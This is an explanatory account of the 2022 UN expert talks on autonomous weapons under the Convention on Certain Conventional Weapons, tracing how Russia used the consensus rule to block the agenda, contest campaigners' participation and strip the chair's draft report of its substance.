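# Russia's procedural obstruction of the UN autonomous weapons talks in 2022

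## The talks, their consensus rule and Russia's position before March 2022

In 2022 a United Nations expert group in Geneva had ten days to discuss rules for autonomous weapon systems, weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine on 24 February, blocked the group's agenda in March, spent much of July disputing formalities and the presence of campaigners, and in November limited the following year's talks to ten days. The group adopted a report, but it contained almost none of the substance its chair had drafted.

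Campaigners who took part in the talks wrote the most detailed accounts of these events. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the chapter on 2022 in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is more detached. But SIPRI also attended the talks, and several of the chapter's footnotes cite *CCW Report*, a newsletter that the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will publishes during the meetings. The official source, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), gives dates, participants and decisions but does not identify any state as an objector.

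The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty is a framework, and the restrictions are in its annexed protocols. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five, on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Klare (2022) explained in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that a ban on autonomous weapons would take the form of a further protocol. Klare also reported that 125 states had joined the treaty. These states, called High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference roughly every five years.

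Between 2014 and 2016 the parties held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons. The chairs reported on the meetings under their own responsibility, so the reports did not commit any state. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, the mandate for these meetings did not indicate what they should produce. The third meeting recommended a more formal body, and in December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which began work in 2017.

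Every party may attend the Group's sessions, and 73 did in 2022. The Group cannot make law. It reports to the yearly meeting of parties, and that meeting, or the Review Conference when one is due, decides whether the Group continues, how many days it meets and on what terms. The text of that decision is the Group's mandate.

### How one objection can stop a session

The mandate for 2022 required the Group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Consensus here means that no state objects, which gives each party a veto. The sequence of decisions runs as follows:

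1. Before the session the parties designate a chair through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal stands unless somebody objects. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil became chair in this way on 11 February 2022.
2. The chair opens the session and asks the Group to adopt its agenda.
3. The Group confirms its rules of procedure, which it borrows from the Review Conference.
4. It organises its work and discusses the substantive item on the agenda.
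5. It considers a draft report and adopts it.
6. The yearly meeting of parties receives the report and decides on the next mandate, again by consensus.

An objection at the second or third step disrupts the talks more than one at the fifth. The Group cannot formally discuss anything until it has an agenda, but a state that dislikes a sentence in the report can have it deleted and let the rest pass.

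The rules in force in 2022 dated from 2016, but the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) explains how they work. The 2016 conference still cited the rules on officers, committees and records by their numbers in that draft, although the wording may have changed in places. The draft's chapter on decisions is a single sentence that refers to article 8 of the treaty and sets out no voting procedure.

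Under the same draft, a delegate may raise a point of order at any time, and the presiding officer must rule on it at once. If the delegate appeals, the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. This seems to favour the chair, since a body that works by consensus will rarely overrule anyone, but a ruling only settles how the rules apply, and the Group still needs agreement to adopt an agenda. The draft limits each intervention on procedure to five minutes but sets no automatic limit on their number, so a persistent delegation can use up much of a short session. A majority cannot easily change the rules, because amending or suspending them also takes a decision of the conference.

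These rules apply to formal meetings, where interpreters translate speeches into the six official languages, the secretariat makes sound recordings, and the Group can take decisions. The chair can also convene the same delegates informally. The normal rules do not govern informal meetings, as Boulanin points out, so delegates can discuss substance while a procedural dispute remains open. However, what they say stays out of the official record, there may be no webcast or interpretation, and the Group can adopt any resulting text only at a formal meeting. The United Nations report on 2022 covers the three informal days in March in one sentence and gives only the dates of the informal meetings that the chair held between April and June.

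Observers may take part but have no say in decisions, and the 2006 United Nations draft gives some of them more rights than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross may participate in the deliberations, so that the conference can use its expertise. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit written contributions at their own cost. They may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Plenary meetings are public unless the participants decide otherwise, while working groups generally meet in private.

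If the meeting's approval requires consensus, one state can prevent a campaign group from speaking. The draft also does not specify whether an expert group counts as a plenary or as a working group. Russia has since called the chapter on observers very vague, according to Reaching Critical Will. In practice, campaign groups had more freedom to speak before 2022 than the draft gives them. Amnesty International and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both made statements at the Group's meetings in 2021.

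### The failure of 2021

The Group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Its mandate was running out and the Sixth Review Conference was due in December. The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, proposed that the conference adopt a political declaration on the Group's achievements and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Bruun (2022) describes the negotiations, using recordings and written submissions, in SIPRI's chapter on 2021, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

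India, Turkey and the United States considered the declaration premature and too far-reaching. They wanted it to rest on earlier agreed texts such as the Group's eleven guiding principles of 2019, which affirm that international humanitarian law (the law that governs how wars are fought) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that merely repeating the principles would ignore two years of progress. Most delegations wanted the term "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed it. India found the passages on the legal review of new weapons too prescriptive. The United States worried that the word "instrument" in the proposed mandate implied a move towards a treaty. Russia rejected the chair's proposal for the mandate altogether and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate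 unchanged.

At its last meeting, on 8 December, the Group agreed on only a few paragraphs. In one of them, it recorded that "no consensus was reached" on conclusions and recommendations. It made no recommendation about a future mandate. The chair issued the substantive sections as a summary on his own authority, which carries much less weight than a text all parties have accepted.

Accounts of who was to blame differ. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular". Klare quotes Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots, who named the United States and Russia. Cuba's objections to the chair's text presumably had a different aim from Russia's, because Bruun lists Cuba among the states that want a binding treaty. Russia was the most thorough opponent in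 2021, but the objections of India, Turkey and the United States would probably have been enough to block the declaration as drafted, even if Russia had stayed silent.

Delegations then worked out a compromise mandate behind closed doors, and the Review Conference adopted it. The mandate instructed the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the existing protocols, but did not commit it to negotiating a treaty. Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days of meetings in 2022, but they got ten, in person, on 7–11 March and 25–29 July. On 17 December sixteen states, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, said in a joint statement that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom". The statement does not name Russia, but Boulanin reads it as a condemnation of the country.

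### Russia's case

Russia's main argument was that existing law was sufficient. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) maintains that international humanitarian law applies in full to highly autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Russia therefore opposed both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium. It added that autonomy can protect civilians, because a machine is not affected by an operator's errors or mental state.

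The United States promoted a "code of conduct". Russia called talks on rules of conduct premature in its paper and, by Bruun's account, would accept at most a non-binding product such as a manual or a compendium of existing law. Klare groups both countries as supporters of a code, which overstates Russia's support.

The PIR Center chapter, which is sympathetic to Russia, explains the country's position by arguing that new treaty restrictions on a weapon require clear evidence that it can never be used lawfully, and that nobody has produced such evidence for autonomous weapons. States such as Austria and Brazil, along with the Red Cross, argue that the law requires value judgements, for instance in telling civilians from combatants, which humans cannot hand over to a machine. The two sides therefore disagree about who has to prove what, and more discussion of existing law would not by itself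 settle that.

Russia's second argument concerned definitions. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", arguing that no autonomous weapons were operating and that states did not agree on what they were. Russia asked for a definition that engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists could all share, that left room for future technology, and that did not sort weapons into "bad" and "good". It offered its defence ministry's working definition, "an unmanned piece of technical equipment that is not a munition", which performs its tasks autonomously, under remote control, or through a combination of the two.

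That category is broad in one respect, because it includes remotely controlled machines. But elsewhere in the same paper, Russia wanted the talks to exclude existing highly automated systems and drones. It also doubted that the weapon should be defined by the functions of identifying a target and ordering the strike, because such a definition would cover systems already in service. On these terms, the talks would concern only future weapons, and the Group could hardly advance before it had a definition, which would require consensus. Chile argued in 2021 that the lack of agreed characteristics should not delay progress and that the matter could wait until treaty negotiations began.

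Russia did not dispute that humans must keep control of these weapons, but it insisted that each state should choose the form of control, and it thought the phrase "meaningful human control" was likely to politicise the debate. In the 2021 paper, Russia acknowledged that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area could make it more predictable and help it comply with the law. This was close to what advocates of regulation wanted, and such limits would fit easily into the two-tier approach, a proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which gained support in 2021. But Russia would not accept them in a treaty, and in 2022 it submitted another working paper on applying existing law.

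Russia nonetheless wanted the talks to stay in the CCW. In 2018 it praised the CCW for striking a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and the defence interests of states. In 2021 it called the CCW "an optimal forum", said moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and asked that the Group keep a mandate to discuss but not to negotiate.

Russia is usually said to value the talks, despite resisting their results, because it wants to be free to develop autonomous weapons and a forum that works by consensus cannot take that freedom away. One reason for doubt is that Russia trails the United States and China in artificial intelligence, so it might be expected to welcome limits on its rivals. But it may also hope to catch up, or doubt that its rivals would keep to the limits.

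Scholars of Russian foreign policy also point to Russia's view of itself as a great power. Russian leaders want to be recognized as the equal of other great powers, in a world that no single state or bloc dominates. The consensus rule gives them that recognition in Geneva, much as the veto does in the Security Council, because nothing can pass without Russia's agreement. The wording of the two papers is consistent with this explanation. Russia warned in 2018 against categories that reflect "the political preferences of a particular group of States", and in both papers it left the form of human control for each state to decide.

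This is an interpretation of official statements and does not establish what caused the policy. It is also hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation, because a state that wants no treaty has good reason to praise the one forum where it can block one. Both explanations imply that Russia would lose if the talks moved, for example to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides and Russia would have no veto. Brazil, Chile and Mexico had raised the possibility of a move at the close of the Review Conference, and Jones assured states that public opinion would be with them outside the CCW.

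## March 2022: the dispute over the agenda and the move to informal meetings

The Group opened its first session of 2022 on Monday 7 March, eleven days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The day before, Acheson (2022) argued in *Autonomous weapons in a time of war*, an editorial for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, that Russia's conduct in Ukraine disproved its claim that existing law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons. The argument has a weakness, since a state that breaks existing law may break a new treaty too.

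### Two days without an agenda

Damico opened the session, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, spoke by video. Most delegations then condemned the invasion, according to Boulanin. Russia responded forcefully and asked the Group to postpone the meeting. It gave several reasons, including that some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva because of Western sanctions, which it called discrimination.

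The other delegations could refuse a postponement, but under the consensus rule they could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022) reports that Russia resisted opening the meeting and then repeatedly took the floor to block basic procedural decisions. Two days into the session, delegations were still discussing whether and how to hold the talks.

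Delegations also spent some of the lost time arguing about the war itself, which other states chose to condemn. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson 2022), the fullest account of the session, reports that the French ambassador spoke of shelled cities, refugees and dead children, while insisting that he did so "clinically, coldly, without anger". But Russia's objection kept the Group from turning to its agenda afterwards.

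The dispute took up two of the session's five days, and the Group had ten days for the whole year. Stop Killer Robots complained, in a statement that Acheson quotes, that a fifth of the year's time had gone on deciding whether to adopt an agenda item. That figure is correct, but it leaves out the three informal days that followed. With those included, the Group lost half of its formal meeting time for the year. It did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, the first day of the second session.

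### Russia's claim of discrimination

Boulanin paraphrases what the Russian delegation said, and Acheson quotes only the words "discriminated against". Russian officials had made a similar complaint about a week earlier, when the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cancelled a visit to Geneva. Russia's mission there blamed an "unprecedented ban on his flight" in the airspace of several EU countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Lavrov Cancels Trip to UN in Geneva* (2022). On 2 March, at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, Lavrov's deputy Sergei Ryabkov spoke of "unlawful unilateral restrictions". He added that Moscow saw them as an attempt to avoid dialogue, according to Interfax's *Lavrov unable to attend Disarmament Conference in Geneva because of sanctions*. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, told Russian television that the UN and the host country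 had a responsibility to "ensure the work of all member countries", Interfax reported separately.

The complaint had a factual basis. Switzerland closed its airspace to all flights from Russia on 28 February, which left the experts a week to find another route. Russia could also have appealed to the Group's mandate, although it is unclear whether it did. The mandate calls for the "widest possible participation" of all parties and for legal, military and technological expertise, and the Review Conference had decided to hold the 2022 meetings in person. A delegation without its specialists from the capital is arguably at a disadvantage in such talks.

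The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, had set a precedent in the same weeks by postponing its review of Russia. It had expected to question 30 Russian delegates, the New Zealand news site Scoop reported in *Russia: UN Human Rights Committee Postpones Country Review*. The committee now expected Russia to appear in July, according to UN Geneva (2022), the UN's information service in the city.

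Most delegations in the Group nevertheless rejected Russia's claim. Acheson, who is openly hostile to Russia's position, gives their replies:

- Germany said that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions were a consequence of an illegal war. Travel from Moscow had become less convenient but not impossible, so the absence of experts from the capital was Russia's deliberate choice.
- Switzerland said that it had no travel restrictions that would prevent Russian officials from entering the country.
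- The United Kingdom recalled that pandemic restrictions had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference in December 2021, and that they had not held up the conference as a result.

Switzerland's answer does not fully address the complaint, which was about flights, not permission to enter. The British comparison is stronger, because Russia did have a delegation in the room. Its diplomats in Geneva also kept working in other bodies. A UN Geneva summary (2022) lists Russia among the speakers at a plenary of the Conference on Disarmament that month.

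The remedy Russia sought is harder to defend than its complaint. If its experts were at a disadvantage, Russia could have asked to let them contribute from Moscow, or for more time on the substance in July. It had little reason to refuse an agenda. The agenda's only substantive item repeats the wording of the mandate, which Russia had accepted in December, and the agenda the Group adopted in July has the same document number as the chair's provisional one. This suggests that Russia had no serious objection to its contents.

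The Human Rights Committee's decision is also a poor parallel, because a review of one country's record can hardly go ahead without that country, whereas dozens of other parties had come to Geneva to discuss weapons. Postponing the talks would not have reopened the airspace either. Russia sent a full delegation in July, so the journey was evidently possible, although by then its experts had had months to plan it.

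Russia therefore had reason to complain about inconvenience at short notice, but this did not justify two days without an agenda. The consensus rule allowed it to block the agenda anyway. Ireland warned that the convention's loss of credibility would become a crisis if individual delegations continued to "weaponise procedural issues". New Zealand said that the Group's inability to manage the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" to the outside world.

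### The move to informal mode

On Wednesday 9 March the chair, Damico, turned the session into an informal meeting. Stop Killer Robots and Boulanin present this as Damico's initiative, while Acheson writes that Russia allowed substantive discussion only in that format. The two accounts are compatible, because Damico found a way around Russia's objection and Russia did not block it.

The live webcast advertised by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, ended at the same time. UN Web TV's recording, *5th Meeting, 1st Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lasts ten minutes and 17 seconds, and the United Nations timetable, *2022 Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), shows a slot of only twenty minutes on Wednesday morning. There were two meetings on each of the first two days, so the fifth would have fallen on Wednesday morning and was probably the last formal meeting before the change.

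Stop Killer Robots had asked for the webcast to continue. The campaign says that the chair supported the request and Russia blocked it, and Acheson also writes that the webcast was stopped at Russia's insistence. Boulanin does not mention this, so the claim that Russia was responsible comes from campaigners. If they are right, Russia undermined its own argument, because a webcast would have let its experts in Moscow follow the talks.

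Meeting informally kept three days of discussion from being lost. States could present their proposals and answer questions about them, and campaigners who were in Geneva could still speak. *Interventions by Article 36 at the UN CCW GGE* (Moyes, 2022) reproduces one such speech, which Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 gave on 10 March. The UN issued the written proposals as numbered documents in August, so they also became part of the official record.

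In *EU lines to take* (2022), a statement of 10 March from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU "deeply" regretted the informal format. It said that formal discussions matter for putting official views on record, for transparency, and for including civil society and international organisations. It also regretted losing two days to procedural issues it considered unrelated to the convention. Journalists, campaigners abroad and officials in capitals could no longer follow the spoken exchanges. Stop Killer Robots noticed less energy in the room, because delegates recognised that one state could keep blocking serious work.

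Without the webcast, Reaching Critical Will could not follow the discussions from Wednesday to Friday, and Acheson states that its reporting on them is second-hand. Acheson therefore uses the word "reportedly" for many of the positions attributed to individual states. The statements that the EU and Moyes published are firmer evidence, but only of what those speakers said.

Russia knew that informal talks have an uncertain status. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* records that at UN talks on cyber security in late March, Russia joined Brazil and Indonesia in asking whether the final report would take note of statements made in informal meetings. In July, the Group on autonomous weapons argued over how its report should describe its own March talks.

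During the three informal days, Russia was mostly silent, speaking only to answer remarks about Ukraine. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, that Russia "boycotted" the session. That is too strong, since the same paper describes how Russia used the meeting to justify the invasion and how many delegates walked out during Russia's closing remarks.

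### Three proposals and a joint statement

Delegations discussed three proposals between Wednesday and Friday. Their sponsors had submitted them just before or during the session, so most speakers asked questions or gave first reactions.

The United Kingdom proposed a document setting out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with agreed best practice. The idea came from Portugal and others, who had in mind texts such as the Montreux Document on private military companies and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Several delegations thought such a document might be useful but would be wholly insufficient. The proposal was close to the manual or compendium that Russia had been prepared to consider in 2021, so the content of the proposals alone does not easily explain Russia's silence.

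The United States, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed principles and voluntary good practices. Supporters considered the proposal a reasonable compromise. New Zealand reportedly objected that it drew heavily on the chair's 2021 summary but left out prohibitions and restrictions, and that it seemed to permit weapons that select targets without a human operator. Palestine warned that voluntary measures would produce different rules in different countries. The paper acknowledged that unintended bias in artificial intelligence could lead to attacks on civilians. Moyes saw this as something to build on and asked how states could consider it lawful to field such systems.

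Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Uruguay, proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol. The Group would first recognise the points on which delegations already agreed, then report them to the parties, and finally recommend negotiating a protocol based on them. The Philippines said there were many common understandings, but that opponents of progress had kept them off the record in 2021. Stop Killer Robots names twelve sponsors, although the official list has ten. The campaign's list matches the sponsors of a separate commentary in favour of a treaty, so the campaign may have confused the two papers.

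The three papers overlapped more than their titles suggest. Stop Killer Robots criticised the US-led paper for restating existing law without setting new standards, but found common ground among the three on the need for human control or judgement, and on limits to where, for how long and against what targets a weapon may operate. Spain reportedly suggested that parts of the US-led text could go into the ten states' protocol. Moyes told the meeting that a clear majority already supported the two-tier approach, including some states that preferred a political document to a treaty.

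The main disagreement was over legal form, and it did not depend on Russia. A handful of delegations repeated their opposition to a binding instrument. South Korea thought common understanding of the weapons was at an early stage, and Israel asked delegates to "avoid apocalyptic imagery". Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues likewise conclude that substantive differences had ruled out a rapid agreement even before the invasion, citing the lack of a common definition and the dispute over the term "human control". A five-day session with a normal agenda would probably have produced a better record of these differences, but it would be very unlikely to have resolved them.

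On the Friday afternoon, Switzerland read out a joint statement by 23 states, including five EU members, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and all ten sponsors of the roadmap. The states asked the Group to acknowledge the central role of the human element in the use of force and to work towards multilaterally agreed rules, limits and prohibitions. They also said that the convention's future as "a viable forum" depended on a substantive outcome. Stop Killer Robots went further and called an alternative process "now inevitable", while the EU continued to describe the convention as the relevant forum.

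### The online meetings from April to June

Damico continued the discussion in the months before July through three rounds of informal meetings, held online on six days. Meeting online removed the travel problem that Russia had raised.

The first round, on 26 and 27 April, covered challenges to the application of international law, possible prohibitions and regulations, and legal reviews of weapons. International organisations and civil society took part as well as states (Acheson, 2022, *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*).

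The second round, on 1 and 3 June, covered human control, ethics and accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022) reports that all states agreed that humans, not machines, are legally and morally responsible for the use of these weapons. The sponsors of the US-led paper argued that no other proposal could achieve consensus. Nine states, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, doubted that the paper would be sufficient. Critics objected that it did not prohibit weapons that humans cannot adequately control. They also objected to its ban on weapons "designed" to break the law, because states rarely design weapons for that purpose and violations usually result from how weapons are used.

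Varella and Pytlak (2022) report in *Building a foundation to protect humanity* that in the last round, on 27 and 29 June, delegations turned to identifying and reducing risks and to good practices for human-machine interaction. The second formal session began four weeks later.

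## July 2022: the draft report and what was removed from it

The Group's second session opened on 25 July more smoothly than the first. Russia sent a full delegation, and on the first day the Group adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules of procedure. The Völkerrechtsblog post *What Have the Recent UN Attempts to Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons Brought?* (2022) credits the change in mood to diplomatic work and informal consultations between the sessions.

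Damico, the chair, built the week around a draft report. His programme of work, which the United Nations report reproduces, gave Monday to the substantive agenda item and the rest of the week to adopting the report. Delegations therefore discussed substance mainly by commenting on his draft. This suited a short session, but it made debating the subject harder to distinguish from drafting the report, which mattered later in the week when delegations argued about the record.

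### The chair's draft

The draft, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2022/CRP.1, followed the two-tier approach. *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36* (Moyes, 2022), a speech from the Tuesday morning, explains the reasoning of its central paragraphs. The law requires people to make judgements about an attack, so they have to understand the weapon, including what will trigger it and what it might hit by mistake. They also have to understand the surroundings where it will operate, so they must limit the area and time in which it can act. Weapons that nobody could use in accordance with these obligations should be prohibited.

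According to Boulanin, paragraphs 17 and 18 of the draft covered limits on the design and use of the weapons, paragraph 19 covered the human involvement that the law requires, and paragraph 20 covered the responsibility of states. The draft referred to human control or human judgement, which looks like an attempt to settle the 2021 dispute over the term "human control".

According to Völkerrechtsblog, supporters of a treaty criticised the draft for not taking a decisive step towards one. States that considered existing law sufficient objected to what was new in the draft.

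Wednesday's discussion, described in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2022), also showed that supporters of the two-tier approach meant different things by it. Seven European states, including France, Germany and Norway, wanted to outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Ireland considered this a useful start but not enough, saying that "weapons that are illegal are illegal". Chile and Mexico opposed treating risk-reduction measures as a category separate from prohibitions and regulations. Pakistan warned that such language implied that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully, which the Group had not established.

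China's version of the approach was narrower still. It would ban only weapons with five features: they are lethal, they work without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to exceed human expectations. China insisted that a weapon must have all five to be banned, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

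These differences mattered much less for a short report recording areas of agreement than they would have in treaty negotiations. Boulanin describes the exchanges on the draft as intense but generally constructive. By Wednesday evening the Group had gone through all the draft's conclusions.

### Russia's working paper

On Monday Russia told the Group that nothing in international humanitarian law, human rights or the principles of humanity made autonomous weapons so unusual that they required "restrictive regimes". It did not want a milder version of the draft. Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022) also records that the United Kingdom defended existing law as suitable for new weapons. But the United Kingdom wanted the Group to write a manual of best practice, while Russia wanted it to focus on how existing law applies.

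Russia set out its case in a working paper, WP.9. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares it with the other proposals. Much of WP.9 describes how the Russian armed forces are supposed to comply with the law: they train personnel, review draft combat documents and give commands legal advice, all under a 2001 military manual. Russia accepts in the paper that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited, but it mentions only prohibitions on use. Most of the other proposals would also ban the development of certain weapons.

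The paper defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Russia's 2018 definition had included remotely controlled machines, but the new definition excludes them, along with drones and existing highly automated systems. This change removes the inconsistency in the earlier paper but also confirms that Russia wanted the talks to cover only future weapons.

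The most distinctive part of WP.9 is its case for the benefits of autonomy. It proposes using autonomous weapons to destroy military targets, guard sites such as nuclear power plants and dams, eliminate terrorist groups and protect civilians. It claims that these weapons can outperform a human operator and make fewer errors. It also argues that machines lack human failings such as vengefulness, prejudice and fear, and so could reduce the risk of deliberate attacks on civilians.

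This argument has some merit, since soldiers do kill civilians out of rage or panic. But a machine free of rage and panic may still be unable to tell a civilian from a combatant or weigh civilian losses against a military advantage. It also offers no protection against a commander who intends to attack civilians. The paper counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm, although critics of these weapons want people in charge partly because they have such attitudes. Russia was also predicting how weapons it described as "prospective" would perform. It called discussion of their risks "emotional", but its own claims about their benefits were no better supported.

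Other delegations mostly replied that the convention was the wrong place for such claims. Cuba said that "there are no good weapons" and that the convention exists to prohibit and govern them. Pakistan argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier to resort to force, and Nigeria argued that algorithms would end up targeting civilians. China, like Russia, saw advantages. China wrote in its paper that military artificial intelligence could reduce casualties among combatants and protect civilians, but it also proposed a ban.

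Cuba objected to WP.9's treatment of responsibility, asking how a human could remain accountable for what a weapon did if it operated without any human involvement. Russia answered that responsibility lies with the person who decides to use the weapon. That resolves the apparent contradiction, because the decision comes before the weapon starts to act alone. Russia did not address Cuba's further point that a state is responsible for the conduct of people under its jurisdiction, even when they act against its wishes.

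### The quarrel over the record

According to *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022), delegations spent most of Thursday afternoon arguing over how the report should describe their work. Russia wanted it to state that nobody had objected to holding most of the March session informally, and that the year's substantive discussions had taken place only on 25 and 26 July.

The first request was misleading. Most delegations had protested for two days and accepted the informal format only because Russia was blocking the agenda. Russia objected when the United States proposed adding this explanation.

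Russia had a better case on the dates. It argued that the March discussions were informal and so could not appear in the report, and reports did normally leave out informal discussions. Others answered that the Group had discussed substance in March, in the online meetings and throughout the July session. They were right, but the chair's programme placed the substantive item at the start of the week and treated everything after it as work on the report.

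The chair issued revised versions of the two opening sections, which contain the record, on the same day. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists them between the first draft of 25 July and the complete revision of 29 July. The final wording is in two paragraphs:

- Paragraph 5 states that the Group "held its meetings in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March. It mentions neither the absence of objections, as Russia had wanted, nor the reason for the format, as the United States had proposed.
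- Paragraph 14 dates the discussion of the substantive item to 25 and 26 July, as Russia had asked. A second sentence adds that the Group considered its draft report from 26 to 29 July.

Russia therefore got the dates it wanted, but not its version of what happened in March. The other delegations kept the reference to the informal meetings in the report, without recording what speakers had said at them. Paragraph 6 implies that the Group had no agenda until July, but the report does not explain why.

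The dispute mattered in practice because the Group's mandate required it to build on its earlier conclusions. Delegations that wanted to move on in 2023 needed a record of progress. A statement that nobody had objected would have cleared Russia of responsibility for the days lost in March.

### Friday evening

Damico spent much of Friday in private talks with delegations, seeking a text they could all accept. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* reports that he returned with a new draft at 17:15, less than an hour before the scheduled end of the session. He had removed the sections on prohibitions and regulations, as well as a reference to the risks of autonomous weapons that delegations had agreed earlier.

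The meeting then had to change rooms and continue without interpreters, a webcast or a recording. The United Nations' timetable for the evening, *Session Program* (2022), shows Room XXVI booked from 18:00 to 21:00. As soon as delegates moved, Russia demanded that campaigners leave.

This was Russia's second challenge in two days to the campaigners' participation. Acheson (2022) writes in *Road to nowhere* that the chair upheld his decision of the day before to let them take part. India had supported Russia's earlier challenge, as Völkerrechtsblog confirms. Stop Killer Robots names thirteen states that defended the campaigners on Friday: Austria, Canada, Chile, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Pakistan, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Acheson's list omits Chile and Mexico but is otherwise the same. Several of these states disagreed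 sharply about a treaty, so states did not have to share the campaigners' aims to defend them.

Russia maintained that the evening meeting was informal and that the rules therefore did not entitle campaigners to attend. Acheson replied that campaigners had attended similar late meetings, including those at which the Group adopted its reports in 2018 and 2019. Russia's claim is also hard to reconcile with the Group's adoption of a report that night, because the Group can adopt a report only at a formal meeting. A formal meeting would presumably have been public unless the participants decided otherwise. Russia could answer this only by arguing that the negotiations were informal and that the meeting became formal for the adoption.

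The consensus rule had helped Russia in March but was of little use to it here, because a chair's ruling on procedure stands unless the meeting overturns it, and Russia could not persuade the other delegations to do that. Russia had more success against campaigners in November.

Russia had much more leverage over the text. According to Stop Killer Robots, it refused any further amendment, so delegations could not even correct grammatical errors. They had to choose between the chair's new draft and no report, and at about 22:00 they accepted the draft. The campaign's account is slightly overstated. According to paragraph 21 of the official report, the Group adopted the text "as orally amended", so some changes must have been made, although the report does not identify them.

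### What the Group adopted

The conclusions and recommendations fill five paragraphs, numbered 16 to 20.

Paragraph 16 repeats the mandate with a small but telling change. The mandate had told the Group to "elaborate" possible measures, and the report records that it "discussed the elaboration" of them. Paragraph 17 then lists the options that delegations had presented:

- legally binding instruments under the convention;
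- an instrument that is not legally binding;
- clarity on how to implement existing law;
- prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law;
- no further legal measures.

The list does not show how many states supported each option. It gives the two-tier approach, which most delegations favoured and which had shaped the first draft, the same weight as Russia's view that no new rules are necessary.

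Paragraph 18 restates that the right to choose weapons in war is not unlimited and says the Group should remain guided by international law and relevant ethical perspectives. Paragraph 19 says that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that may involve autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law. Paragraph 20 recommends that the Group continue its work and "intensify" its consideration of proposals. It doesn't specify how many days the Group would meet in 2023, because Russia insisted on ten while most delegations wanted twenty. The November meeting of the parties had to decide the number.

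The largest cut from the chair's draft was the material on human control. The conclusions do not mention human control or human judgement, the need to understand a weapon before using it, or limits on the area and duration of its use. They also omit the category of prohibited weapons, the passage on risks, and a sentence calling the convention "the appropriate forum".

State responsibility is the one substantive point that clearly survived from the draft. Völkerrechtsblog considers it the session's main breakthrough, because earlier discussions had concentrated on individuals, and disagrees with Acheson's description of the report as "hollowed out". The point had broad support. Both the US-led paper and the ten states' roadmap included it, and Argentina wanted to also cover non-state armed groups. But the paragraph applies a general rule of international law that already covered every weapon.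 Having the Group's agreement in writing may be useful, but unlike the deleted paragraphs, this one gives no new instructions to commanders or weapons designers.

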